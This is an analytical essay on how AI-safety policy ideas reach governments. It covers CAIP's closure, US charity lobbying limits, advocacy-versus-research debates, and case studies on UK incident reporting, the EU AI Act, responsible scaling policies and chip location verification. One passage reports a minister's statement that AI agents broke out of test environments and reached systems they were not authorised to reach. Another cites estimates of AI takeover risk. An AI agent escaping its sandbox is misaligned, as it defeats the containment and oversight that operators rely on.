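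By May 2025 the Center for AI Policy was running out of money, with about $150,000 left and spending of $133,000 a month. According to a notice on its website, it ceased most operations in June 2025, and restarting would cost about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000.

Green-Lowe says that the funders who turned CAIP down gave him no specific criticism of its work, and he blames a shortage of political expertise among grantmakers. A former member of his policy team gave more weight to CAIP's own mistakes, saying that it hired too quickly and put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and that two founding members left early, partly because of disagreements about direction. The same person wrote that "we don't really know" whether the work had any impact. CAIP was preparing for a crisis that would make Congress want a strong AI law, and none came while it was operating. Before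 a crisis, it can be hard for a funder to tell a well-prepared group from an ineffective one.

### How much a charity may lobby

CAIP's legal form made fundraising harder. It was a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can lobby without limit in pursuit of its purpose, but donations to it aren't tax-deductible. Most American research groups are 501(c)(3) charities, which accept legal limits on lobbying in return for deductible donations.

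The default rule is that lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, which is uncomfortably vague. A charity can instead choose a fixed spending limit under section 501(h) of the tax code. For a group that spends $3 million a year on its charitable work, the limit is $300,000:

| Part of annual spending | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
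| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $1,500,000 | 5% | $75,000 |
| Total | | $300,000 |

A charity may spend only a quarter of this, $75,000, on urging the public to contact legislators. If it overspends, it pays a 25 per cent tax on the excess, and it can lose its tax exemption if it exceeds the limit by more than 50 per cent over four years.

CAIP could not have done the same work as a charity. A charity with its budget of $1.6 million could have spent at most $230,000 on lobbying. Green-Lowe estimated that about 40 per cent of CAIP's work was compatible with charitable status, which means roughly $960,000 of the budget went to work that wasn't.

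The limit on lobbying spending stops rising at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year. An institute the size of RAND would therefore have little more than three times the allowance of a group that spends $3 million a year. A specialist group may gain from handing its proposal to a large think tank, but the permitted lobbying doesn't increase in proportion to the think tank's size.

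A lot of useful contact doesn't count towards the lobbying limit. Lobbying, for this purpose, means communicating a view on specific legislation to somebody involved in making it. This includes proposals that no member has introduced yet, so giving an aide a draft bill and asking her boss to sponsor it normally counts. Asking an agency to change one of its own rules doesn't count, and neither does giving advice that a legislative committee has requested in writing.

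The law also exempts "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research". Such work may take a position if it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions. A charity can't send it only to people on one side, and the work must not directly urge readers to act on the legislation. A paper could conclude that companies should report stolen model weights within three days, but a cover note asking an aide to back a bill on the subject would be lobbying. Green-Lowe thinks many charities are more timid than the law requires. In his example, a researcher who says it is pointless to ban exports of one chip while allowing a close substitute is stating a technical conclusion.

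### Orphaned policies

After CAIP's funding collapsed, Green-Lowe wrote seven essays about what he thought had gone wrong in the wider field. His *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025) calls a policy "orphaned" if it is a good idea that nobody has worked out in detail or taken to people with the power to enact it. He lists eleven, including visas for AI researchers, insurance requirements and an international crisis hotline. He attributes the backlog to a shortage of advocates.

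To measure the shortage, he checked organisations' websites and staff members' LinkedIn pages. He classified people in the US mainly by job title, and divided managers and support staff according to what their organisation did. He counted 202.5 full-time equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He left out government employees, most professors and people opposed to any AI governance. He also left out CAIP's own staff because they were about to lose their jobs. Counting all ten CAIP staff as advocates would have lowered the ratio to 3.1. He didn't publish the list of names, so others would have to rebuild it to check his classifications.

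The count's biggest weakness is that it relies on job titles, when many researchers at specialist groups brief officials themselves. Green-Lowe allows for this by assuming that researchers spend 10 per cent of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as full-time advocates, which gives a ratio of research to advocacy of about 2.8. If they spent 30 per cent of their time on it and were equally effective, the ratio would be only 1.2. The count also misses most handoff work, because a think tank fellow who takes a proposal to a committee has a research title and would be either counted as a researcher or left out.

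The ratio matters to Green-Lowe because he thinks research helps only by making advocates more effective. He compares researchers to surveyors, one of whom can save a thousand carpenters a lot of trouble, while five can't do much for a single carpenter. The comparison is weaker if officials read papers and phone researchers directly, or if researchers go to work in government.

One reader replied that a field should propose far more policies than it drafts and discard ideas at every stage, because a few policies probably account for most of the possible benefit and some that look good at first turn out to be impractical or harmful. This reader thought only three or four of the eleven were clearly good. Green-Lowe answered that he didn't mind having five or ten times as many ideas as drafts, but objected to spending five or ten times as much *time* on ideas.

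Both can be right. Suppose an idea takes one week to propose and ten weeks to draft properly, and four of eleven ideas deserve drafting. The field would then spend 11 weeks proposing and 40 drafting, so drafting would take 78 per cent of the work even though there would be nearly three times as many ideas as drafts. The reply therefore justifies a long list of undrafted ideas, but not a workforce that mostly produces new ones.

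### What happened to two of the orphans

One of the eleven was an antitrust waiver for safety talks, an idea Green-Lowe traced to a 2021 proposal by LawAI. Competition law makes it risky for rival companies to agree on how they run their businesses, possibly including which safety standards they follow. Green-Lowe suspected that executives found this risk a convenient excuse and that companies didn't really fear prosecution. In 2025 he complained that nobody had even drafted a letter for the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division to sign.

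By September 2026 the idea had powerful backers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that coordinating the pace of AI development would require an antitrust waiver, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would not wait for one (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). Four consumers then quoted both statements in an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) mentions a July bill by Senators Banks and Schiff that would let AI companies share information about threats, but this is unconfirmed.

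The companies approached both Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the chair of the Federal Trade Commission also doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have legal ways to do much of this work together. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of contributors in November whether an exemption was needed, and one of the answers it offered them was that existing law makes one unnecessary.

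By 2026, officials distrusted the companies' motives, and the request had grown from permission to discuss minimum standards to permission to slow down together. These were bigger obstacles than the lack of a draft letter. The companies had their own reasons to ask, so their campaign is poor evidence that the 2021 proposal influenced anyone. A modest draft from a charity might have raised less suspicion in 2025, but it might also have attracted no interest.

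Another orphaned proposal concerned industry standards. Green-Lowe wanted advocates to persuade AI companies to commit publicly to following NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. He also wanted scorecards to test whether they kept that commitment, and called the company ratings from the nonprofit SaferAI a good first step. Segerie's *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) reports that Anthropic has the highest SaferAI score, at 35 per cent, and that a company that adopted every rival's best practices would reach only 59 per cent.

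Green-Lowe's goal of holding companies to written standards made real progress through binding rules, without the campaign for NIST's framework that he had in mind. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and enforcement of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was due to begin in August 2026. A policy may be called orphaned merely because nobody is promoting one particular version of it. A third item on his list, monitoring computing power, already had a partial sponsor when he wrote, since Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, which deals with chip location.

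### Entering late with finished advice

Green-Lowe wanted researchers to write bills. The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting makes a similar argument about ministries, where the equivalent of a bill is the paper that asks a minister to choose between options. The organiser of a Swift Centre competition argues that most AI policy work targets the first two of the eight stages of a government decision, when somebody notices an issue and others draw attention to it. A review of technical risks gives little help to an official with 15 minutes to read and 48 hours to make a recommendation, because it leaves out the legal and political difficulties she has to solve. The organiser recommends going straight to the advice stage with a paper like the one the official's own staff would write, or to implementation with a draft law. Fewer people then have to pass the idea along, so it is less likely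 to be garbled or dropped.

The competition gave entrants forecasts for five AI scenarios and a four-page template based on real government submissions. Entrants had to advise a named political leader. The 29 entries covered subjects such as British military doctrine for autonomous weapons and India's exposure to a crash in the AI chip market.

This tested whether people could write such advice, not whether officials would use it. The organiser describes going directly to the later stages as "incredibly successful" but gives no cases that an outsider could check. The method also depends on knowing that a decision is coming and getting the paper to the person who will make it. Groups without contacts in the department usually don't know the timetable or which options officials have already rejected. The organiser accepts that somebody has to do the earlier work. The claim that officials prefer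 a finished document does match what congressional staff told Akash.

The organiser also criticises new AI groups for copying established think tanks. The organiser argues that these think tanks' reports are often long and overcomplicated, and that their influence depends less on quality than on closeness to power. The Centre for Policy Studies in London, for instance, has written much the same kind of report for years but has far more influence when its friends in the Conservative Party are in government. If so, a new group gains little influence by copying their reports. It can't copy their friendships, which is a reason to hand a proposal to a think tank that has them, at least while those friends are in office.

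### Political will as the bottleneck

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie runs the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which works with ministries in Paris and with international bodies. In July 2026 he argued that AI safety no longer lacks policy ideas. Few of the people in charge believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, he wrote, so companies and governments are failing to apply measures that experts already agree on. He estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about this risk, and that at least a third of those he has met in international forums don't know that serious people are worried. He would like one advocate, or possibly three, for every researcher.

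He admits that he has "skin in this game", since his organisation does the kind of work he wants funders to support, and tells readers to discount his argument accordingly. He takes his figure of 3.6 researchers per advocate from Green-Lowe, so the two essays don't provide independent counts. His estimates of what policymakers believe come largely from his own meetings, and nobody has surveyed the policymakers themselves.

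Segerie reported that only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance contained the word "takeover". A reader used an AI model to search for the same idea in other words and found 108 submissions, or 7 per cent, that raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie agreed that his keyword was too narrow, but maintained that fewer than 1 per cent explicitly discussed human extinction or disempowerment, having found about nine that did. The correction weakens his example, but most submissions still did not mention the risks he cares about.

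To show how much political will could achieve, Segerie cites estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent if the world carries on roughly as now, and 7 per cent under a strong international agreement. He later raised the second figure to 19 per cent, which lowers the estimated reduction in risk from 84 per cent to 58 per cent. These are one forecaster's judgements. Even if they are right, they cover only the value of an agreement, so a funder can't use them to work out how much closer another lobbyist would bring one.

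Segerie expects "almost nothing" from a single half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff, citing a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. He wants many independent voices to repeat the message, and asks funders to stop treating that repetition as waste. Industry already meets officials often enough to do this, and in 2023 had seven times as many European Commission meetings on AI as civil society. But policymakers may also have heard the argument and rejected it. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, reported after the 2026 Delhi summit that people in global policy circles often think talk of very powerful AI discredits the speaker. Segerie replies that this calls for messengers who are independent of American companies.

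A lack of research can delay a policy even when the political will exists. Governments began negotiating a nuclear test ban in 1958 but couldn't reliably detect underground explosions. A comprehensive treaty came only in 1996, after decades of government-funded seismology. Bargaining over other issues also delayed it, but advocacy could not have solved the detection problem. Proposals to verify where chips are, or what they are computing, could also be held up by missing technology.

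### Trusted insiders and think tanks

In *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026), Segerie's account of his own methods supports using intermediaries more than his argument about numbers does. He says he started out with what he calls the bazooka, arriving with urgent talking points and delivering them regardless of what the official wanted. He now prefers to be a "useful assistant" who finds out what the official is working on that month and sends a short note about it, even if the subject isn't his own main concern. The official may later call him for advice. About 70 per cent of CeSIA's work is private memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker.

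He thinks this matters most in the executive. A legislature has hundreds of members, so a bad first meeting with one of them does little harm. In a French ministry or an international body, three or four connected people may decide everything. But an election can remove all of them at once.

Established think tanks have often spent years being useful in this way, which is the best argument in these accounts for handing a proposal to one. A commenter on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* who had worked on AI policy in Washington says, without giving examples, that think tank staff have no formal power but know their subjects, and that congressional offices often call on them instead of lobbyists to help write bills. Segerie says CeSIA gets into some technical and diplomatic meetings partly because officials don't see it as an advocacy group.

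Green-Lowe draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks AI safety groups that present themselves as mainstream national security institutes are hard to tell apart from thousands of other policy professionals, so nobody has a special reason to call them in an AI emergency. His objection is to imitating a think tank, and a group can hand a proposal to one while keeping its own identity.

Private work is also hard to check. A reader who works in the French AI safety field doubted that CeSIA had caused the outcomes for which it claims partial credit, and pointed out that nobody can correct poor advice they never see. Segerie replied that some of his claims could be checked then or soon would be, such as specific changes to a G7 reporting framework for AI companies, which CeSIA had suggested directly. None of these writers traces a proposal from a specialist group through a think tank to a government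 decision, so they base their case for handoff on general impressions of whom officials trust.

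## Documented cases of proposals taken directly to government

Practitioners can describe their own meetings, but they rarely see what officials did afterwards. Official records show part of this, because legislatures publish dated bills and amendments, often with a minister's reasons for accepting or refusing them. In Britain, the European Union and California, researchers can use these records to compare what an organisation asked for with what the government did.

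### How process tracing works

Process tracing is a method for explaining a single event, such as the passage of a law. A researcher first dates each step between the original paper and the decision, including consultations, amendments and votes. She then lists the rival explanations and, for each one, asks which documents should exist if it is true and which would be hard to explain if it is false.

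The American political scientist Stephen Van Evera named the tests this involves. A true explanation has to pass a hoop test. For example, the proposal must predate the decision, and somebody involved in the decision must have had a chance to see it. Passing proves little, since hundreds of papers predate any law. A true explanation can fail a smoking-gun test, but passing one is strong evidence. If a bill repeats an unusual sentence from a group's paper, for example, the drafter almost certainly used the paper.

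An email in which the drafting official asks a group for wording is much stronger evidence of influence than a broad resemblance between the group's paper and the clause, as some invented figures show. Suppose a researcher initially puts the chance that a group caused a new clause at 20 per cent, and that clauses broadly resemble the group's paper in 80 per cent of cases where the group mattered and 50 per cent of cases where it didn't. Finding a resemblance raises the chance only to 0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5), or about 29 per cent. If researchers can find such an email in 30 per cent of cases of real influence and 2 per cent of the others, finding one raises the chance from 20 to 79 per cent. Failing to find one lowers it only to 15 per cent, because most influence leaves no such email.

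If officials ignored a paper for two years before acting, the paper alone can't explain why they acted when they did, so the researcher also has to look for what changed just before the decision.

### AI incident reporting in Britain

In *AI incident reporting*, a paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), Shaffer Shane proposed that Britain collect and investigate reports of AI incidents, as authorities in aviation and medicine do with accidents. He wrote that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had no central picture of them. According to Verdict, CLTR released the paper just before the July 2024 general election, hoping the next government would take up the proposal.

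CLTR had already worked on the subject with a better-connected partner, a security centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) wrote a briefing for British policymakers on behalf of both organisations, calling for developers to report information about their models to regulators. Shaffer Shane suggested that incident monitoring could be part of the "central function" that the UK Government had announced in February 2024 to assess AI risks across sectors.

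The new Labour government had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced them by October 2026 (Rough, 2026, *AI safety*, House of Commons Library briefing). The closest available legislation was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the duty of energy, health, water and digital companies to report cyber incidents.

PauseAI UK, a group that campaigns for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI, was the first organisation to get AI incident reporting formally debated as part of that bill. In January 2026 it sent written evidence to the committee of MPs examining the bill (PauseAI UK, 2026). Under the bill, an incident's significance depended on its size, such as how many users it affected and for how long. PauseAI UK objected that this would miss new kinds of AI failure that did little damage. Nobody would record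 the cause, and the same model might then fail in the same way somewhere more important. The group therefore drafted amendments that would make a new type of AI failure count towards an incident's significance, even if somebody had prevented the harm.

Parliament's record of the debate on 5 February, reproduced in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), includes Amendment 1, tabled by the MP Iqbal Mohamed, which matches PauseAI UK's draft word for word apart from the paragraph's letter. Another amendment repeated, almost word for word, the group's draft rule that technical information about incidents involving such systems must reach the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, within 72 hours. It differed mainly in how it defined the recipient. The match would be hard to explain unless Mohamed or his office had used the group's text.

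But the amendments failed. Kanishka Narayan, the minister, said the bill was "technology-agnostic" and that singling out AI would give undue priority to one source of risk. The opposition spokesman who had moved the amendments for Mohamed didn't support them either and withdrew them. In March an MP asked whether the bill would cover "novel failure modes" in AI systems, a phrase very close to PauseAI UK's. In his reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan described the bill's general reporting duties. The King's Speech in May, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, contained nothing on further AI regulation, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. When the bill reached the House of Lords in July, the opposition's Earl of Effingham complained that AI did not appear to feature in it, according to the transcript published by Westminster Brief. Howse (2026) reported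 that other members described an "AI-shaped hole" in the bill during the same debate.

The government's position had changed by the autumn. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 7 September that over the summer AI agents had broken out of test environments and reached systems they were not supposed to reach. He announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build the capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) added on 12 October that ministers were considering how the cyber bill could require organisations to identify and report near misses. A week later, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government tabled an amendment on understanding AI cyber incidents and preventing repeats, with secondary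 legislation and a consultation to follow.

| CLTR's recommendation to DSIT in 2024 | What ministers had announced by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| A system for reporting incidents in the government's own use of AI in public services | Nothing in either of the autumn statements |
| Ask regulators and experts where the worst reporting gaps are | A promise to discuss changes to the cyber bill with parliamentarians, technical experts and operators |
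| Build capacity in DSIT to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly with a pilot database | A response capability for AI agents, announced by the Cabinet Office, with no mention of a database |

The third recommendation matches best, although the government's version is narrower and a different department announced it. CLTR's paper also covered biased decisions about benefits and harmful advice from AI companions, neither of which appears in the autumn plans. The government moved towards the near-miss reporting that PauseAI UK had spelled out in its draft amendments. But such reporting is standard practice in aviation, so officials could have got the idea from CLTR, from PauseAI UK or from neither.

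The summer's incidents explain the timing much better than any paper does. The same minister refused AI-specific reporting in February and was preparing it in October, while CLTR's argument had been available throughout. Rough also presents the response capability as an answer to the incidents. However, the £115 million came from the Defence Investment Plan, and governments usually spend many months preparing such plans. If ministers agreed the money before the summer, the incidents can't explain it, and earlier advice from groups such as CLTR becomes a more plausible cause. A dated internal business case would settle this.

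Others were pressing for similar measures. The MP Alex Sobel proposed a power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency (*Alex Sobel's amendment*, hosted by the campaign group ControlAI). By September peers were also asking for emergency powers (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). CLTR had made a related argument a year earlier, warning that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" (quoted in Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). Howse reported on 4 September 2026 that ministers were considering powers to restrict access to dangerous AI systems (*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill as govt weighs extra*). Shaffer Shane had described incident reporting as the consensus among experts and several governments, which makes it harder to credit any one organisation with the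 idea.

The October clause appears to go well beyond incident reporting. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, and that Parliament would have very little time to examine it. To support her case, she cited a finding by GovAI, a specialist group, that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States.

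The evidence for crediting CLTR with the 2026 measures is weak. Its work came first and addressed the relevant problem, but neither of Narayan's autumn statements mentions CLTR, and the measures share no distinctive wording with its work. CLTR more likely helped officials decide what to do once the incidents had persuaded them to act, as Kingdon's idea of a policy window would predict. The evidence of PauseAI UK's influence is much stronger, but it concerns only amendments that the government rejected.

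### General-purpose AI in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI systems according to their intended purpose. Software for sorting job applications would face strict rules, for example, while a spam filter would face almost none. The draft left a gap for general-purpose models such as GPT-3, which have no single intended purpose. A company that built a recruitment tool on such a model might be held responsible for flaws that only the model's developer could find or fix.

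The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, pointed out this gap in its August 2021 response to the Commission's consultation. It asked lawmakers to extend the Act to general-purpose systems. The Future Society, which had a team working on EU policy, argued for similar changes. Both organisations made their proposals directly, through consultation responses, briefings and meetings with officials and members of the European Parliament.

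In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing negotiations among the member states, proposed that releasing a general-purpose system should not by itself bring the developer under the Act. This was the first official text to deal with the subject, and it did roughly the opposite of what the two groups wanted, so anyone measuring uptake by searching for the phrase "general purpose AI" would wrongly include it. France took over the chair in 2022 and reversed the approach, drafting duties for developers whose general-purpose systems might end up in high-risk uses. The member states adopted a version of these duties on 6 December 2022.

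ChatGPT can't have started the process, although the most popular rival explanation is that it forced lawmakers to act. France had put duties on general-purpose systems into a draft more than six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the member states adopted their position six days after the release. ChatGPT very probably made the outcome more important. In June 2023 the Parliament voted for its own, more detailed rules on what it called foundation models.

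The final text differed from both earlier versions:

- **What FLI asked for in 2021:** that the Act cover general-purpose systems, so that responsibility would not fall only on the companies that adapt them.
- **What the member states adopted in 2022:** that the requirements for high-risk systems apply to general-purpose systems that could be used in high-risk ways, once the Commission had worked out how.
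- **What became law in 2024:** that all developers of general-purpose models document them and have a copyright policy, and that developers of models with "systemic risk" also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

A blueprint that The Future Society published in September 2023 more closely matches the two levels of duty in the final law. It put heavier obligations on the most capable general-purpose models than on the rest. Spain, then chairing the member states, circulated options with a similar tiered structure the following month. The blueprint may have had an influence, but regulators often use tiers, and the AI Act already sorted other systems by risk. Negotiators also needed a compromise that would spare smaller European developers, particularly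 after France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models in November 2023.

Many others wanted the gap closed. European companies that build on American models had a commercial reason to want duties shifted to the developers of those models. In April 2023 more than 50 AI researchers and policy experts publicly urged the EU not to exempt general-purpose AI. Officials could also have seen the problem themselves, because GPT-3 had been public since 2020.

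The evidence for crediting FLI is moderate for the early stage, when few organisations were working on the question and FLI raised it within months of the first draft. It is weak for the final rules, which came out of bargaining among governments with strong interests of their own. The most useful missing evidence would be the French officials' working papers from early 2022 and a record of whose submissions they drew on.

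### From petitioner to drafter

The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice on how developers could meet their duties. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs across four working groups to write it. Markus Anderljung of GovAI became a vice-chair of the group on governance inside AI companies. Others with a background in AI governance research included Marta Ziosi of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and Daniel Privitera, founder of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank on AI policy. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part by commenting on drafts and attending meetings.

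A drafter can add a sentence directly, while a petitioner has to persuade a drafter to add it. Once added, the drafter's sentence stays unless someone persuades the drafters to remove it. If 50 points are disputed and there is time to reopen only ten, the other 40 stay as first drafted. Drafters also see everyone's comments, so they can find wording that meets a company's practical objection and keeps the purpose of the rule. When a vague phrase in the Act has two reasonable readings, drafters choose between them, and outside groups may not know that the choice is being made.

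The chairs couldn't add duties beyond the Act, they had to agree with one another, and the Commission and the member states had to judge the result adequate. Companies could also refuse to sign. The drafters published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final code on 10 July 2025, two months after the Act's deadline.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which Anderljung had earlier co-written, proposed that developers of the most capable models assess their risks, let outside experts examine them, match safeguards to the results and monitor for problems after release. The safety and security chapter of the code contains all four recommendations. It requires, for instance, a written safety framework and independent outside evaluation before release. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for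 a qualified evaluator without finding one.

The resemblance is close, but the Act already required evaluations and incident reporting, and several large developers had published safety frameworks before the drafting began. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the working group on technical safeguards, and other chairs held similar views. The published drafts show what changed between versions but not who wrote each line. Specialist researchers as a group certainly shaped the text, because they wrote it. The public record offers no strong evidence on how much the code would have differed if the AI Office had appointed somebody other than Anderljung.

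The AI Office appointed people for their expertise and independence, not to represent their employers' proposals, so GovAI did not get a paper adopted into the code in the way that PauseAI UK got an MP to table its amendment. Years of published research probably helped Anderljung get the appointment, an effect that comparing texts can't detect.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The code is still voluntary in 2026, but the legal duties behind it have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers that break these duties. Companies that haven't signed the code have to show in some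 other way that they comply.

### Safety frameworks that reached law through companies

Some proposals reach government because companies adopt them first, without the research organisation taking them there or handing them to a think tank. One example is the published safety framework. On 26 September 2023, METR (then called ARC Evals), a California nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, proposed that each developer publish a "responsible scaling policy". In it, the company would state how capable a model it could handle with its existing safeguards, and at what point it would stop deploying or developing more capable models until those safeguards improved.

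METR could still be the source of the idea, although Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September, a week before METR published. METR had tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before their release that spring and was in regular contact with both companies, so it could easily have shared the idea before publishing it.

In October 2023 the British government published guidance for AI companies ahead of its safety summit at Bletchley Park. The first practice it listed was "responsible capability scaling", a name so close to METR's that it is probably not a coincidence. OpenAI published its own framework in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks with risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

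California turned part of this into law in September 2025 with SB 53, a year after the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards they apply, how they use outside assessors and how they protect model weights. A company that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

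SB 53 adopts a weaker version of METR's proposal. A company has to describe its thresholds and safeguards, but it doesn't have to name a point at which it would stop, which was arguably the central part of the proposal. The company also writes the commitments that the state will hold it to, which gives it a reason to keep them vague.

The findings at the start of SB 53 show that legislators were openly building on what companies already did. The legislature noted that major developers had voluntarily made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them disclosed enough. Building on existing practice made the law easier to pass, since the largest developers would have to change little and couldn't plausibly call the requirement unworkable.

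The companies' behaviour has other possible explanations. Matching safeguards to the level of danger is an old idea, and Anthropic modelled its safety levels on those used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Companies may also have welcomed a voluntary policy because it could put off stricter rules. SB 1047 would also have required written safety protocols, so California might have reached a similar law without any company going first. Still, METR described the specific combination of capability thresholds, matching safeguards and a public commitment before almost everyone else, and it was working with the companies that adopted that combination.

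The evidence of METR's influence is strong for the spread of frameworks among companies and moderate for the law. This is the best-supported of the three cases, although METR never had to persuade a legislator to introduce a bill. It depended on access to a handful of developers, who already had a reason to listen because they had wanted METR to test their models. Few specialist groups have such access, and those that do can expect companies to drop the parts of a proposal that would burden them most.

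## Documented cases of handoff to established institutions

A specialist group without METR's access to AI companies can instead work through a partner that officials already know. In four cases since 2023, an established institution was the intermediary between early work on AI governance and a government decision, though only the chip-tracking case is clearly a handoff by a specialist group.

### From monitoring computing power to tracking chips

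In March 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, published *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for how governments could check compliance with an agreed rule on training large AI models. AI chips would occasionally save a copy of the model's weights, and the developer would keep a record of the training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and rerun parts of the training to see whether the saved copies matched the record. Somebody would also have to track who owned the chips, because a developer could otherwise break the rule using chips the inspectors didn't know about.

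The US government had a more immediate reason to want to know where chips were. It began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and smugglers evaded the rules by selling through shell companies in other countries. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate that 100,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million. The estimate came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works mainly on defence and foreign policy. CNAS had been publishing on the problem since October 2023, when its fellow Tim Fist wrote a report on chip smuggling with Erich Grunewald of IAPS.

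Their two organisations worked together again on CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), where the handoff happened through co-authorship. CNAS (2024) announced the report as a collaboration with IAPS and listed its first author, Onni Aarne, as an IAPS consultant. The other two authors, Fist and Caleb Withers, were at CNAS.

The report's central idea was a security module on every high-performance data centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless it had up-to-date software and, where required, a valid operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. The chip could also prove facts about its use, such as how much computation a training run had taken, without revealing the customer's data. The report estimated that leading firms could close the remaining technical gaps in 18 months to four years.

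They asked the White House to set up a working group under NIST by executive order. They also wanted the Commerce Department to promise easier access to foreign markets to chip companies that added the security features.

Shavit had written about verifying limits on AI training, and smuggling mattered to him mainly as a way to evade them. The CNAS report reverses these priorities, presenting export control enforcement as the promising near-term use and international agreements on AI training as a later one. This made the idea relevant to a law that American officials were already struggling to enforce. CNAS may have suggested the change, but IAPS was already studying smuggling, so its researchers could have made it on their own.

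### Finding a chip by timing its replies

The method that later attracted most attention appears in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which IAPS published under its own name. In it, Brass and Aarne compared three ways to check where a chip is. A chip could work out its own position by GPS, but anybody can fake a GPS signal with about $200 of equipment, and the signal may not reach inside a data centre. It could report nearby mobile masts or wifi routers, but a determined smuggler can fake those too. Brass and Aarne preferred timing how long the chip takes to answer a message.

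Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Tokyo messages a chip and gets an answer 8 milliseconds later, the signal has covered at most 1,600 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 800 kilometres of Tokyo. No part of China is that close. The chip signs its answer with a cryptographic key stored inside it, so another machine can't reply in its place. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make an answer from Beijing arrive within 8 milliseconds.

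The method is much better for checking whether a chip is outside a forbidden country than for finding a missing chip. Its precision ranges from about 10 to 1,000 kilometres. A regulator could also misjudge distance by assuming typical internet speeds instead of the physical maximum, because a private fibre line is faster than the public internet.

Brass and Aarne estimated that a software-only scheme would probably cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a larger IAPS estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 new servers, at about $25,000 each. At that price, $1 million would pay for 13 servers over three years. The lower estimate makes sense for a few servers near the most likely smuggling routes, but not for worldwide coverage.

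Later in the year CNAS (2024) released a follow-up paper on chip security by Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri. Burga was an IAPS fellow, and IAPS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* describes the work as co-written with CNAS researchers. By the following May he had moved to the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, where he explained location verification to journalists. A small group of people was now making much the same case from several organisations, which a committee aide might have mistaken for agreement among independent experts.

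### What the Chip Security Act took from the papers

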